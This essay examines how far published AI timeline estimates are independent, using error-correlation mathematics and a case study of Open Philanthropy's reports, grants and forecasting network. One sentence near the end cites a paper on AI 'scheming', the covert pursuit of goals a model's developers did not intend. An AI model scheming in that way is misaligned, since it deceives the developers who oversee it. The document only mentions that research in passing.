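# How independent are AI timeline estimates? Shared networks, shared sources and the forecasters outside them

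## What an AI timeline estimate is and when two estimates count as independent

An AI timeline estimate is a date, or a probability by a date, for the arrival of some defined level of advanced AI. Examples include "a 50% chance by 2040" and a curve that assigns a probability to every year of the century. Nobody can check an estimate against the actual arrival until it happens, so readers who want to know how far to trust a date look for agreement. If many informed people name similar years, those years seem well supported.

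But many of the people who publish these estimates know each other, read the same reports and rely on the same funders. Some have adjusted their numbers after hearing each other's. Twenty such estimates therefore contain less information than twenty reached separately. Readers can use established statistical methods to estimate how much less, if they know roughly how correlated the forecasters' errors are.

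### What the estimates measure and who publishes them

Most estimates are of when either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The two could arrive years apart, because AGI is defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI also depends on what happens once people use such systems.

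Both phrases are too loose to forecast, so publishers add their own conditions, which differ greatly. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), compared three publishers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public, asked when AI would outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Its median date was 2050. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts an "automated coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median for it was mid 2028. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, predicted "AGI 2027"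 without defining it. Some of the gap between 2027, 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from forecasting different things rather than from disagreement about the speed of progress.

Forecasters can interpret the same definition of AGI differently. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, ran an essay contest on the chance of AGI by 2043. It defined AGI as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) interpreted the definition as requiring AI to be at work on a large scale by 2043. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities, including 16% for running costs below $25 an hour and 60% for cheap, capable robots, and arrived at 0.4%. Their strict interpretation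 explains part of the gap between this estimate and the judges' range. They stressed that an expensive or uneven AGI would be far easier to achieve.

Several groups publish AI timeline estimates. Grantmakers need dates to decide what to fund now. Research groups such as the AI Futures Project build models and revise them every few months. Forecasting sites collect predictions from anyone who registers and publish a combined figure. Metaculus is the best known of these sites for AI questions. Survey teams contact hundreds or thousands of machine learning researchers. Company leaders give dates in interviews and have a commercial interest in short timelines.

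Studies that compare forecasters usually contrast domain experts with superforecasters. Domain experts are participants whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of the field. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led. An American intelligence research agency sponsored those tournaments from 2011 to 2015, and thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for more than 500 geopolitical events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, reserve the name for the top 2% of forecasters at the end of each year and report that they stayed accurate in later years, when an advantage due only to luck would have faded. However, the questions covered events such as elections and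 wars over a period of months, so accuracy on them is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting when a technology will arrive decades from now.

### The network

"The network" here means the researchers, forecasters and grantmakers connected through effective altruism, the rationalist forums and common funders. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it is a main source of money and people for work on AI risk. Many of the same people discuss reasoning, probability and AI on the rationalist forums, chiefly the website LessWrong. Describing someone as part of the network does not imply bad faith.

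*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of this group by social scientists outside it, traces how its ideas develop and spread through four channels: online community-building (career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Forecasting therefore helps form the community as well as being something its members produce. According to the abstract of a talk on the same research at Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy, members now work throughout the tech industry, academia and policy organisations, so their views reach the public from institutions that look unrelated. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a criticism from closer to the community, argues that researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived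 them of some of its strengths.

Membership in the network is a matter of degree. Sanders, who co-wrote the 0.4% estimate, worked at OpenAI, won money in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks and wrote for a contest set up by the network's largest grantmaker, but argued that the contest's judges were wrong. Counting Sanders as an "insider" would ignore that disagreement, and counting Sanders as an "outsider" would ignore those ties.

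### Shared evidence, deference and selection

Forecasters can resemble each other for three quite different reasons.

The most obvious way two estimates can fail to be independent is by relying on the same evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland both relied on measurements by METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a software task (in human working time) AI systems can complete. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues called the trend in these measurements the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. When METR revised its method and tested new models, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Both were right to respond to new data, but if METR's tasks turn out to be a poor guide to real engineering, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction, as will those of everyone else who extrapolates the same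 trend. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in relying on the METR trend alone and added two other methods, one based on extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue.

A person defers when they move their estimate toward someone else's because of who that someone is, without assessing their reasons. People in the network use the term "independent impression" for the estimate a person would give from their own assessment of the arguments, before deferring to anyone. Deference often makes sense for the individual, but it creates a problem for anyone who later combines the estimates, because it makes them less independent.

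*Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) calculates what is lost when experts consult each other once before they report. Suppose three experts' own answers are 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. If the other two each average their answer with that of the expert who said 5, and that expert averages all three, the reports become 3, 3 and 4, and the overall average rises to 3.33. If everyone had consulted the expert who said 1 instead, it would have fallen to 2.67. With ten forecasters around one central figure, the same rule gives the central person's original view 46% of the weight in the final average and each of the others 6%. That average is then about as informative as the average of four independent views. Consulting makes the group's average less accurate, even though it makes each of the nine followers more accurate, since the average of two independent views has half the error variance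 of one.

In this model, the loss comes from hubs, the forecasters whom many others consult, rather than from consultation itself. If every forecaster consults the same number of others, the final average is exactly what it would have been without any consultation. There is also good evidence that real conversation improves forecasts. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and Mellers and colleagues report that the teams did significantly better four years in a row. Team members shared facts and reasons, whereas a person who copies a respected colleague's date passes on only a number. In an information cascade, where each newcomer copies those who came before, many matching estimates may rest on very little evidence.

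Selection can produce agreement among people who have never communicated. Suppose that equally able analysts hold dates spread evenly between 2030 and 2070, and that only those with a date before 2045 find the subject urgent enough to work on. The published average will be 2037 or 2038, while the average of the whole group is 2050. Recruiting more people through the same filter would not remove this bias. Funding can act as a second filter. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, who studied effective altruism as a philanthropic practice in global health, cultured meat and AI safety, describe various and contested ambitions within it to direct the production of knowledge. A funder who thinks AI is urgent will tend, in good faith, to support people who agree, and those people will then have time to write long reports about timelines.

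These causes can look identical from the outside. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) uses the example of two doctors who give the same diagnosis. They may have used the same test results, conferred, or trained at the same place. The correlation between their reports may be equal in all three cases, but a faulty laboratory misleads both doctors only if they relied on the same test. For AI timelines, the remedies also depend on the cause. New data helps against a flawed common source, asking people for their independent impressions helps against deference, and only going outside the usual pool of forecasters helps against selection.

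### Agreement and correlated error

Agreement is not suspicious in itself, because good evidence also produces it, as when astronomers all predict the same eclipse. It is a problem when forecasters miss the truth in the same direction. The error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how much they do this. It is 0 when knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when everyone misses by the same amount.

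Correlation between people's judgments is much easier to measure than correlation between their errors, and the two are easy to confuse. Two thermometers in the same garden give similar readings all year because both follow the temperature. If the variance of the temperature is nine times the variance of each thermometer's error, the readings correlate at 0.9 even when the errors are uncorrelated.

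*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects correlations between experts' judgments in other fields. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, each given the same five pieces of information, forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 in studies of medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures show that experts' judgments are strongly alike, but not how much their errors correlate. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert weighs a set of cues and adds some random noise. The correlation between experts rises as the noise shrinks, so careful experts agree more than careless ones do. The correlation between the cues plays the largest role in the model, which is relevant to AI timelines because many indicators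 of AI progress rise together.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose n forecasters each estimate a date. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², one variance for each person and one covariance for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of their average, σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. A group of m fully independent forecasters of the same quality would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

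effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent estimates that would carry as much information as the n correlated ones. The result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, which remarks that the upper bounds on the information dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

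| Error correlation ρ | 10 forecasters count as | 100 forecasters count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Two forecasters don't need to share much for their errors to have a correlation of 0.5. If each averages their own view with that of the same third person, and the three views are independent and equally accurate, the correlation is exactly 0.5. It is the same if each relies equally on a common report and on private evidence that is just as good.

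At that level of correlation, ten forecasters count as 1.82 independent ones. An eleventh from the same circle adds 0.015. An outsider of equal skill whose errors are uncorrelated with the group's adds 1, about 66 times as much.

Suppose the ten insiders average 2040 and the outsider says 2060. The best combination weights the two sides by how much information they have, 1.82 for the insiders and 1 for the outsider, so the outsider gets 35% of the weight and the combined date is about 2047. A simple average of all eleven estimates gives the outsider one-eleventh of the weight and a date of about 2042. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains this error more generally. In its model, an average gives the right weight to information that everyone shares and too little to information that only one person has. The error shrinks when nearly all the information is shared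 and is largest when one forecaster has evidence that the others lack.

The 2047 estimate assumes that the outsider is as accurate as an insider and that their errors are independent. If the outsider's error variance is twice an insider's, the best combination drops to about 2044. If it is five and a half times as large, the head count is exactly right. If the outsider is equally accurate but has read some of the same material, so that their errors correlate at 0.25 with the insiders', the best combination is about 2046 and the outsider adds 0.34 to the effective number instead of 1. Much of the disagreement between insiders and outsiders over AI timelines is about error variance and correlation, though usually in informal terms. Insiders doubt that generalists know enough, and outsiders doubt that another report from the same circle adds any new information.

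The formula also treats each forecast as just a number, which discards information. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) examines experts who depend on each other because they share some of their data. For example, if two experts have each seen ten equally informative observations, five of them the same, they have seen fifteen between them. Their errors correlate at 0.5, and averaging their answers gives the accuracy of about thirteen observations, because the five shared ones get too much weight. Someone who asked which observations they shared could get the accuracy of all fifteen. Similarly, a reader of timeline reports can often learn more by finding out what each one is based on than by averaging the dates.

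### Ten advisers who all say 70%

Many timeline estimates are probabilities. Dependence has a more surprising effect here, because it can change the combined probability even when all the forecasters agree.

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) used the hunt for Osama bin Laden as an example. Advisers gave President Obama probabilities from about 35% to 95% that bin Laden was living in a certain compound in Pakistan. Tetlock asked his audience to imagine that every adviser had said 75%. If the advisers all have the same information, the combined estimate is 75%. If one has satellite pictures, another has intercepted messages and a third has spies on the ground, and none of them have talked to each other, the combined estimate should be higher. How much higher depends on how correlated their information is, which Tetlock's example doesn't include. He told the story with 70% instead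 of 75% in an interview on 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) combines experts' probabilities using a normal model in which the experts are equally correlated. Each expert's probability p is converted to odds, p/(1 − p), so 70% becomes 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the prior is even and the experts are well calibrated and all give the same answer, the combined odds are a single expert's odds raised to the power of the effective number of experts. That number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between any two of them.

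If the ten share all their information, the power is 1 and the answer stays at 70%. At ρ = 0.5, the power is 1.82, the odds are about 4.7 to 1 and the answer is about 82%. If the ten are independent, the power is 10, the odds are nearly 4,800 to 1 and the answer is over 99.9%. Ten identical statements can therefore justify anything from 70% to over 99.9%, and the statements alone are not enough to tell which answer is right. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand advisers could not raise the answer above about 84%. Also at ρ = 0.5, a single independent dissenter who said 30% would lower the ten advisers' answer from 82% to 67%, whereas someone who wrongly took all eleven to be independent would still answer 99.95%.

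The even prior matters as much as the correlation. Kahn's model adds up how far each expert has moved from a shared starting probability. If that probability was already 70%, ten experts who say 70% have added no information, and the combined estimate is 70% however independent they are. There is no agreed starting probability for AI by a given year, so two careful readers could draw different conclusions from the same unanimous panel.

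Forecasting teams have applied this idea by extremizing, which means pushing an averaged probability toward 0 or 1. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conversation at an effective altruism conference, Tetlock described five advisers who reach 70% separately and said that his team's algorithm turned such a figure into roughly 85%. In Kahn's model, with five advisers, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. The method won tournaments, though Tetlock conceded that it did "occasionally crash and burn". Its success doesn't measure independence alone. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that random error tends to drag an average of probabilities toward 50% because the scale stops at 0 and 1, so some correction would help even a group with little diversity. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, repeated a worry from the opening remarks of the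 philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, that the movement's members might become clones of one another and could then no longer treat their similar beliefs as reinforcement.

### What the model leaves open

Nobody has measured ρ for AI timelines. Tetlock's work suggests that a proper estimate takes some 500 questions with known answers and thousands of forecasters. AGI will arrive only once, if at all, and the dates people have given for it have not been scored. The examples use 0.5 because it is a round number, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. In the table, ten forecasters count as more than five independent ones at ρ = 0.1 and as little more than one at 0.8.

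The effective number also counts in units of one forecaster's present accuracy, so it can make a well-informed group look worse than it is. If ten people honestly pool everything they know, they will all give the same answer, and the formula will count them as one source even though that source is as good as the ten were together. Defenders of the network can fairly say that years of open argument on public forums have done some of this pooling. The formula cannot show whether that argument spread evidence or mainly spread the conclusions of a few prominent people.

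In some theoretical models, two reports from one source can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than two reports from independent sources. These models are exceptions to the "variety of evidence thesis" in philosophy of science, which holds that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Landes (2020) reviews them in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*. If an unreliable instrument gives random readings, then two matching readings from one instrument suggest that it works, and this gain in trust can outweigh the benefit of a second instrument. This exception matters less for AI timelines, because people usually suspect a group of forecasters of sharing a bias, not of making random errors. In another model, an unreliable source always gives the same answer whatever the truth, and reports from two independent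 sources always confirm more than repeated reports from one. Some exceptions return in a third model, where even reliable sources sometimes err and unreliable ones only lean toward one answer.

Better mathematics may not improve the estimate soon. Bayesian networks are the standard tool for tracing which reports depend on which evidence. Pilditch and colleagues argue that they work for a few witnesses but break down when witnesses talk to each other in even a small social network. They regard this as a limit on what the tool can represent, which more computing power would not remove. The single number ρ is a crude summary of many interconnected conversations that nobody has recorded.

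People outside the network may not be independent of those inside it either. The closest available test is to compare forecasts about AI with outcomes that are already known. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected progress to be too slow, with superforecasters and the public furthest off. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. One period of surprising progress isn't enough to estimate a correlation, because a single shock can make even independent forecasters err in the same direction. But the shared error does suggest that the outsider with ρ = 0 in the worked example is an ideal case, and that real outsiders, such as the superforecasters who met domain experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT),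 probably add less than 1 to the count.

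## Open Philanthropy's timeline reports and the organisations it funds

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has written timeline reports and funded several other organisations that produce estimates, so it is a good case for examining how much separate evidence lies behind connected estimates. In 2016 its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10%, and wrote that AI risk would get a lower priority without that belief. A reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a forum post by Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the passage. Over the next five years Open Philanthropy's staff wrote a series of reports bearing on when such AI might arrive, partly to inform its grants.

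### How the reports reach their dates

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody could afford it. People usually call this the biological anchors report, because Cotra estimated the computation from six comparisons with living things, or anchors. The smallest anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the largest is the computation in all animal brains since neurons evolved. Another assumes a model with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. The other three assume a neural network comparable to a brain, and differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. With 2020 methods, training would have taken about 10²⁸ calculations on the smallest anchor and about 10⁴¹ on the largest. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language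 model, took about 3 × 10²³.

The requirement then falls as methods improve. Under Cotra's assumptions, as reproduced by a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, it halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it reaches a floor between 100 and 100,000 times below the 2020 level. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and companies spend more on training. Each anchor implies a year in which companies can first afford the required computation, and a weighted mix of the anchors gives a probability for every year. Cotra counted AI as transformative if using it everywhere it was profitable would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the 2020 result as a probability of roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Cotra considered medians from about 2040 to about 2090 plausible.

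Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. (AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human cost.) Each year counts as a failed trial, and each failure lowers the chance that the next one succeeds. If the chance of success in the very first year was 1/N, then with Davidson's preferred settings the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). Multiplying out the chances of failure for the 16 years after 2020, when there had been 64 failures, gives

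chance of AGI by 2036 = 16 / (N + 79)

Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for estimating an event's probability from its record so far, is equivalent to N = 2. This gives 20%, but assumes that AI researchers had an even chance of succeeding in their first year. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious technical goals and chose N = 300, which gives 4%.

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also tried two other definitions of a trial. Counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system gave 15%. The final estimate puts 30% of the initial weight on each of the three versions and 10% on AGI being impossible, which gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Davidson set the weights by intuition, and other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave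 between 1% and 18% by 2036.

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky considered these two reports alongside a survey of AI researchers and several works on economic growth and the history of AI. He defined transformative AI more loosely than Cotra did, as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

| Estimate, as Karnofsky read it | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
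| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own conclusion | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

Karnofsky did not publish a formula for the last row. A plain average of the three rows above it would be 57% by 2100, so his conclusion leans toward Cotra and the survey. That is reasonable because Davidson offered the 8% as a starting point for people to update with evidence about actual progress, and the other two rows contain such evidence.

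### How many separate lines of evidence

Karnofsky's summary links to nine pieces of work. Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique for a 2022 exercise in testing influential arguments, found that only three of the nine give a probability of transformative AI by a given year. Six came from Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky had disclosed that many did. Davidson wrote two of those six, and Cotra, Joseph Carlsmith, David Roodman and Luke Muehlhauser wrote one each. Davidson's acknowledgements thank the other four for their comments, along with Karnofsky and Katja Grace, the survey's lead author. Davidson, Cotra and Grace, who each wrote or led one of the three dated forecasts, and Karnofsky, who combined them, had therefore been in contact over at least one of the reports.

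For the version that counts computation, Davidson also took from Cotra's draft the past and projected fall in the price of computing, the upper figure for spending on a single training run ($100 billion by 2036) and the computation performed by evolution. He took the figure for the human brain from Carlsmith. Cotra and Davidson both relied on an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that better methods had cut the computation needed for a fixed result 44-fold in seven years.

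Davidson's three central results, weighted at 30% each, contribute 1.2, 2.4 and 4.5 percentage points, so the version built partly on Cotra's numbers supplies more than half of the 8%. Without that version, and with the other weights scaled up, the estimate would be about 5%. Even with the borrowed numbers, the two reports differ by a factor of four on the chance of success by 2100, because Davidson's method gives so much weight to the decades of failure.

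Davidson chose the year 2036 so that readers could compare the result with Karnofsky's 2016 statement, which looked 20 years ahead. Karnofsky's figure for 2036 was "more than 10%" both before and after the reports. This is a lower bound, so it could stay the same even if his estimate rose, and he may simply have judged well the first time. Karnofsky also wrote that the early arguments came mostly or entirely from other people, that he and his colleagues often relied on impressions of what those people thought, and that the reports were an attempt to state the case clearly enough for critics to attack it. This is an unusually frank account of deference, and it also means that the reports tested a belief their sponsor already held.

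Simon and Vasco tried to reconstruct the missing formula. They fitted a curve to each of the three dated forecasts and weighted each by its precision, the reciprocal of its variance. Cotra's report got 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and Davidson's report 5%. If those precisions were a fair guide to accuracy and the errors were independent, the three together would carry about 1.5 times as much information as Cotra's report alone (1/0.65). If the errors of the survey and Cotra's report had a correlation of 0.5, adding the survey to Cotra's report would increase the information by only about 4%, because a less precise source that tends to be wrong in the same direction adds very little. Both figures rest on assumptions, since a narrow curve shows its author's confidence rather than the forecast's accuracy, and nobody knows the real correlation. The nine links probably contain as much information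 as one to two dated forecasts, and closer to one if the survey and Cotra's report share much of their error.

Karnofsky's estimate may still be right. Simon and Vasco concluded that it was reasonable in light of its sources, although their own combined curves put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at no more than 41%. They wanted a clearer definition of transformative AI and an explicit statement of the weights. They also suggested checking whether timeline research done in China had been missed because of the language barrier. That suggestion deserves more attention than it got, since work by people who had never read Cotra could add far more to the count of independent estimates than another English-language report.

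### Outside reviewers

Open Philanthropy looked for people who might find mistakes in the reports. According to Karnofsky, it commissioned reviews of Cotra's report from machine learning researchers and of Davidson's work from economists and specialists in probability, and Carlsmith's study of the brain drew on more than 20 conversations with experts. Two of the six reports, Roodman's and Muehlhauser's, had no such review. Karnofsky conceded that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but thought that none had found a report contradicting a clear expert consensus.

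Some reviewers were closer to the network than others. Simon and Vasco's list of reviewers for Cotra's report includes Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Marius Hobbhahn, who had a grant for AI safety research from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund. Davidson's readers included the philosopher Alan Hájek, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson's tone was not deferential, and his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal papers, which state their assumptions up front, with papers that scatter them so that the reader has to dig. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* publicises a review from April 2020 in which Roodman, who was inside the network, objected mainly to the "ecumenical" approach of Cotra's draft.

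Reviews like these reduce the risk of plain errors, and they are better evidence of good faith than most published timelines offer. They add less independence, because reviewers of a finished model usually comment on its parts and seldom produce their own estimate from different evidence. A well-reviewed report therefore still counts as one source.

### Grants to other forecasting organisations

Open Philanthropy has given money to a prominent provider of each of four sources that someone might consult for a second opinion: surveys of researchers, public forecasting sites, studies of superforecasters and data on computing trends. It lists six grants to AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, publishes records of grants to Metaculus (*Metaculus — Platform Development* and its successors from 2023 and 2024) and to the institute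 that ran the XPT and runs LEAP (*Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*). Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* reproduces the funder's notice of a grant to Epoch AI, which studies trends in machine learning.

| Recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $32,000 (2016), $100,000 (2018), $50,000 (2020), $364,893 (general support), $345,000 (expert survey), $620,000 (2023) | $1,511,893 |
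| Metaculus | $5,500,000 (May 2022), $3,000,000 (April 2023), $2,750,000 (April 2024) | $11,250,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $6,305,675 over three years (December 2022) | $6,305,675 |
| Epoch AI | $4,132,488 over two years (February 2025) | $4,132,488 |

These come to about $23.2 million. The true total is higher, because the same records list earlier support for Metaculus (July 2019), for Epoch AI (April 2023) and for planning work by Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist (October 2021). Metaculus had also received over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by August 2022, according to the EA Forum.

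Some of the links go beyond shared funding. Open Philanthropy names Davidson and Cotra as the investigators for its $50,000 grant to AI Impacts. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* dates the grant to November 2020, two months after Cotra posted the timelines report. The grant's investigators were thus forecasting the same event as its recipient. Epoch AI thanked Davidson for detailed feedback on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), its visual guide to Davidson's report. METR, whose measurements Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on, has hired former Coefficient Giving employees, according to Transformer.

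Open Philanthropy's documented connection with the AI Futures Project is intellectual. Kokotajlo, who works at the project, agrees in the replies to Yudkowsky's post that his own arguments for short timelines built on Cotra's. Another commenter quotes him calling Cotra's report the best thing ever written on the subject and arguing that everyone should derive their timelines from variations on its model. Kokotajlo kept the framework but argued that the training requirement was much too high, and arrived at a date around 2030 instead of 2050. This doesn't show who funds the project, but it does show that two forecasters can share a model and still disagree by 20 years. Yudkowsky argued that if one method can give either date, people must be choosing the date by intuition and then looking for inputs to match.

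A grant's influence depends heavily on what it pays for. Metaculus users and the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys don't work for the funder, and most of them will never ask it for money. A grant to the organisers can influence which milestones they define, how they word the questions and whom they invite, but it gives the respondents no particular reason to name an early year. Epoch AI's own staff, by contrast, choose which trends to measure and how. If they mismeasured the growth of computing power, every forecaster who used their data would repeat the mistake, whoever had paid for the work.

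Good Ventures says the 2022 Metaculus grant was meant to give Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others better planning tools. A grantmaker that depends on forecasts has some interest in their being right, which counts against the suspicion that it would pay for forecasts that agree with its views.

### The argument over insularity

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues (Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, according to Princeton CITP) traced the AI safety community's ideas through its forums, forecasts, papers and prizes. Their study's main claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI), follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers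 in the evenings.

This descriptive study explains how a belief could spread, but it doesn't compare members' predicted dates with those of similar people outside the community, so it cannot show how far the community's estimates err together. It also provides little evidence about whether the arguments are good, since a community can recruit with a true belief as easily as with a false one.

The imaginary student is quite realistic. Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collected accounts of how people came to work on AI risk. One is from Hobbhahn, the reviewer of Cotra's report, who was handed *Superintelligence* in the first week of university in 2015 and later founded the safety organisation Apollo Research. Another is from a leader of the MATS training programme, who met Karnofsky and Cotra at a workshop on AI risk.

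Asya also reports a survey that the funder ran in 2023. Of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% listed a programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team was supporting among the four greatest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025, ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. It chose respondents who had already entered the field or were close to it, so the 60% does not measure how many people such programmes persuade. As far as the published results show, the survey did not ask whether the programmes changed anyone's timelines. But it is good evidence that the funder has helped decide who works in the field, and those people write most of the network's estimates.

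Transformer raised a related worry about the safety field in general. Researchers, funders and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and homes, which may lead them to mistake groupthink for truth. The article cites a paper on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals a model's developers did not intend), which warns that a small set of overlapping authors who expect AGI soon may over-interpret their results. In the same article, Hobbhahn defended close contact because it lets people share results at once. Even the fastest conferences, Hobbhahn said, take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Transformer published the criticism even though Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

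Karnofsky had already accepted much of this in 2021, agreeing that the discussion of transformative AI was too small, homogeneous and insular. He replied that waiting for the field to mature could take decades, which was too long, and that wider attention was the best way to attract a fatal counterargument. He also rejected leaving the question to AI researchers alone, comparing it to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. These are fairly strong reasons to act on an uncertain forecast, but they do not make the forecast itself any better supported.

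Open Philanthropy also offered money to its critics, and one of its contests drew Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4%. Such prizes bring in arguments that the usual channels would miss, though the people being criticised still choose the winners. Comparing the judges' probabilities before and after they read the entries would be a good way to measure how much the criticism moved them. Simon and Vasco's critique had at least a small effect. After they asked about Muehlhauser's report in an earlier draft, Karnofsky added a note that nobody had reviewed the report.

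### Whether funding moves estimates

Yudkowsky made the most direct accusation: that Open Philanthropy's timelines were too late, that a median some 30 years away controlled its funding before ChatGPT, and that its prestige drowned out people who expected AI sooner. Outsiders tend to suspect the network of dates that are too early. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly Cotra's and Carlsmith's views. He suspected that grants might distort research through a mixture of selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", but had no estimate of the share of each.

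Several replies disputed this. One respondent with some inside knowledge agreed that a 30-year median fairly summarised the organisation's view around 2020, but said it made little difference to technical grants. People preferred to prepare for early arrival, the respondent said, because their work could have more effect in that case. Another cited the 2016 statement as proof that the possibility of AI within 20 years had driven the grants from the start. The organisation's researchers also disagreed with one another. Davidson's 2021 report implied later dates than Cotra's, but his subsequent report on the speed of AI progress implied much earlier ones, and Cotra moved to shorter timelines in 2022. Cotra had also warned in 2020 that the draft's conclusions were not yet the organisation's "institutional view".

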